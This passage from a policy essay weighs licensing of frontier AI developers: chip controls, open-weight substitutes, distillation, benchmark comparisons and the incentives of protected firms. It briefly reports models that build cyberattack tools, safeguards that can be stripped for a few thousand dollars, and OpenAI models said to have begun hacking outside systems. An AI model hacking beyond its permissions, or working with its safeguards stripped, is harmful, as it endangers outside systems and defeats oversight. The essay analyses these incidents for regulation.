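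Smith makes a more urgent case for approval. Developers keep discovering new abilities in their models after release, so a rule that applies only once harm has occurred may come too late. Smith would make licences conditional on regular testing during training and again before release. Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about the tests weaken this proposal, but they are not a reason to let developers judge the results alone.

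### Chips as the input to withhold

AI developers need advanced chips, and very few companies make them, so governments could withhold chips as they withheld frequencies from would-be broadcasters. But governments would have less control over developers who already have chips, because a chip works for years after its sale, while a broadcaster needs its frequency every day and cannot store it.

Withholding AI chips is a good way to keep newcomers out but a poor way to discipline an incumbent. If a government stopped all chip sales to a company that already owned 100,000 chips, the company could go on training models, although it would gradually fall behind. A company with no chips could not start. A drug quota is more useful for discipline because a manufacturer uses up its ingredients and has to ask for more.

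Smith's plan would partly correct this by licensing data centres as well as developers. In the example from Lawfare, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. A regulator could then tell a cloud company to cut off a developer at once. Smith also has a good reason to start licensing before release, since a spy could steal a model from a badly protected data centre during training. Developers that own their data centres would be harder to cut off than those that rent.

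Kapoor and Narayanan argued that controls on compute would provide a few years' delay at most. Their main example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train. They put the cost at under $1 million. The hourly prices they quoted imply a cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, though they noted that bulk buyers usually pay less.

The largest data centre now has thousands of times the computing capacity that Falcon used, so withholding chips could keep a newcomer away from the frontier for longer than the Falcon example suggests. But the compute needed to match an older model appears to be falling faster than it did in the other example, an image classifier. The compute needed to train that classifier fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year, while the compute needed to match a given frontier model is estimated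 to fall by a factor of two to six a year.

Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that controls would only delay the spread of a given capability. Supporters of licensing can reply that a delay of a few years would be worthwhile if developers used it to make their models safer. The delay would be worth much less if other developers didn't have to wait.

Developers can also make up for a shortage of chips by training their models on answers from somebody else's. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, based on a seven-month investigation of Chinese models, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities. A government that licensed chips but ignored this practice would leave a second necessary input uncontrolled.

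### Open-weight models as substitutes

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. A company that uses one needs no account with the developer, and the developer can't withdraw it later. If training a frontier model in the United States required a licence, open-weight models would be the closest equivalent to the money-market funds that competed with banks.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the leading models and keep the weights of their best ones private. Chinese developers release open-weight models that are some months behind. In the autumn of 2026, France's Mistral and then Amazon released open-weight models. Amazon (2026) compared its model, Ergo, with several rivals. The scores are percentages, except on the office automation test, which has its own scale.

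| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, open) | Ergo (US, open) | Mistral Large 4 (France, open) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, closed) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office automation) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Amazon's private tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

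Kimi and Ergo beat the closed models on the first two tests and trailed badly on the others. The private tasks are probably the better guide, because Amazon kept their data out of training and had no commercial reason to publish a test on which its own model was beaten. Kimi and Ergo still beat OpenAI's previous generation on those tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 55.3. The comparison slightly favours the open models, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November.

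Businesses don't need the best model for every job. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that cost at least $5,000 each to run, and estimates that one of them could take six months to replace.

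Neither company paid the Chinese developers anything, so a regulator who searched sales records for unlicensed AI, as one might for unlicensed drugs, would miss both. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that users can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products. Its report compares this with the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the same warning about the cost of acting late. But the telecoms equipment, such as radios on masts, was easier for officials to find than a renamed model inside another product.

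For a safety licence, dangerous abilities matter more than customer service. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest model from China's Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools without help. This made it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Five months is not much less than six, and the American developer is a competitor of Zhipu, but even a six-month gap would matter a great deal to a licensing agency.

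Suppose a review takes 12 months, and open-weight developers match each American model five months after it is finished. The public could then download a comparable model seven months before the American one went on sale. If the review took two months, the American model would come out three months before the open-weight one. Even the NRC's new, faster reactor reviews may take 18 months.

This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep up while American models were under review. If they depend on collecting answers from those models, delaying a release would slow them too, and Chinese models would be a weaker substitute than they appear. The committees say that much of China's apparent progress rests on such copying. But the committees are hostile to these developers, and proof that a company copied does not show how far behind it would be otherwise. Still, anyone who cites Chinese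 models as proof that licensing is futile has to explain how their developers would fare without American models to learn from.

Congress could restrict the substitutes. The 2025 Senate bill counts the release of an open model as deployment, so it would cover a company like Amazon, but it would do little about weights that people have already downloaded from abroad. The chairmen of the two House committees want more American open-weight models, to win customers back from Chinese ones. If they succeed, there will be more developers and more freely available models, which a limit on entry is meant to prevent.

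Foreign governments might adopt similar rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once approved medicines on easier terms than the United States, and that many observers now consider Europe stricter. But a dangerous medicine mostly harms patients in the country where it is sold, while people anywhere can misuse an AI model once it is released. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek agreements banning superintelligence worldwide. Until other countries agree, an American AI licence would lack the kind of treaty that supports the drug quotas.

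Wheeler's answer to the same problem was to have a new agency set standards for the effects of all AI, instead of licensing a few large developers. As head of the FCC, he had helped to close a pirate radio station run from a Brooklyn attic with an ordinary laptop and a cheap transmitter. He expected "pirate AI" to be just as easy to set up, because freely available models are not scarce in the way frequencies are. His example of regulating effects was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits because it emitted a weak radio signal. The FCC did not regulate how the toy worked or how many companies made toys.

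In 2024 Wheeler described open models as less powerful but good enough for many uses. His claim that they are good enough has held up better than his claim that they are less powerful. The growth of open-weight models supports his argument that a licence for a few developers would miss much of the market, but it also weakens the case for the standards he proposed instead. The FCC could leave the toy trade open because no toy could do much harm and the approved design kept the signal weak. But someone who downloads Zhipu's model can remove the safeguards, so a test before release would not guarantee how the model behaves afterwards. Wheeler's standards would still work for companies that sell services to the public, because regulators can identify and fine them.

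### Whether protected developers would be careful

The last premise depends on the charter value argument, in which a bank's owners avoid gambling because failure would cost them their future profits. Suppose six more months of testing would cost an AI developer $20 billion in lost sales, and skipping the tests would create a 5 percent chance of an accident after which the regulator would revoke its licence. The developer will test if the licence is worth more than $400 billion, because the expected loss from skipping the tests is then more than $20 billion. A limit on competitors could raise the licence's value above $400 billion, but the threshold rises to $800 billion if the regulator would revoke the licence after only half of such accidents.

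Investors already expect enormous profits from the leading developers. According to reports that Basu cites, Anthropic had a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in September 2026, and OpenAI was seeking money at about $1.4 trillion. The prospect of future profits does not seem to have been enough to make these companies consistently careful. Basu describes the White House Accord as a response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI has also shown some restraint, delaying its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

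These failures don't disprove the charter value argument, because no developer had a licence to lose. Regulators close a bank when its gambles leave it insolvent, but an AI developer may stay solvent after its model harms outsiders. Limiting entry would not add the missing penalty for that harm.

The nearest equivalent to losing a charter is the "corporate death penalty" that Sanders and Casar propose for companies that break their ban or pause. It would take away all of a company's future profits. But a government that relied on three developers might be reluctant to close one, just as governments are reluctant to close their largest banks.

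Carpenter and Ezell describe how a regulator can penalise a company by delaying its next approval, which is a milder threat than revoking its licence and perhaps a more credible one. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company has reason to keep the FDA's good opinion. An AI regulator could likewise delay a developer's next model and leave its existing ones on sale. It would have to do so after near misses, much as bank regulators must step in before a bank fails, because revoking a licence after a catastrophe would be too late.

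The details of the licence would affect how quickly a regulator could act. Mark and Scher advise legislators to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because the government must follow fair procedures before taking it away. A secure licence is worth more to its holder, which should make the holder more careful, but it also takes longer to revoke.

Even a credible penalty would leave the protected developers competing with one another. Banks under a limit on entry can still bid for each other's deposits, and three AI companies could still race to release the best model. The companies might spend the extra profits from protection on faster chips. Wheeler's account of broadcasting is discouraging, because licence holders there shed their duties but kept their protection.

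Kapoor and Narayanan add that having few developers creates risks. If thousands of applications depend on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, much as one pipe layout put many French reactors at risk. They also worry about employers who all use the same model to screen job applicants. Suppose each of five employers has a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate. The chance that all five reject her is about one in 3,000 if they use unrelated models, but one in five if they use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time.
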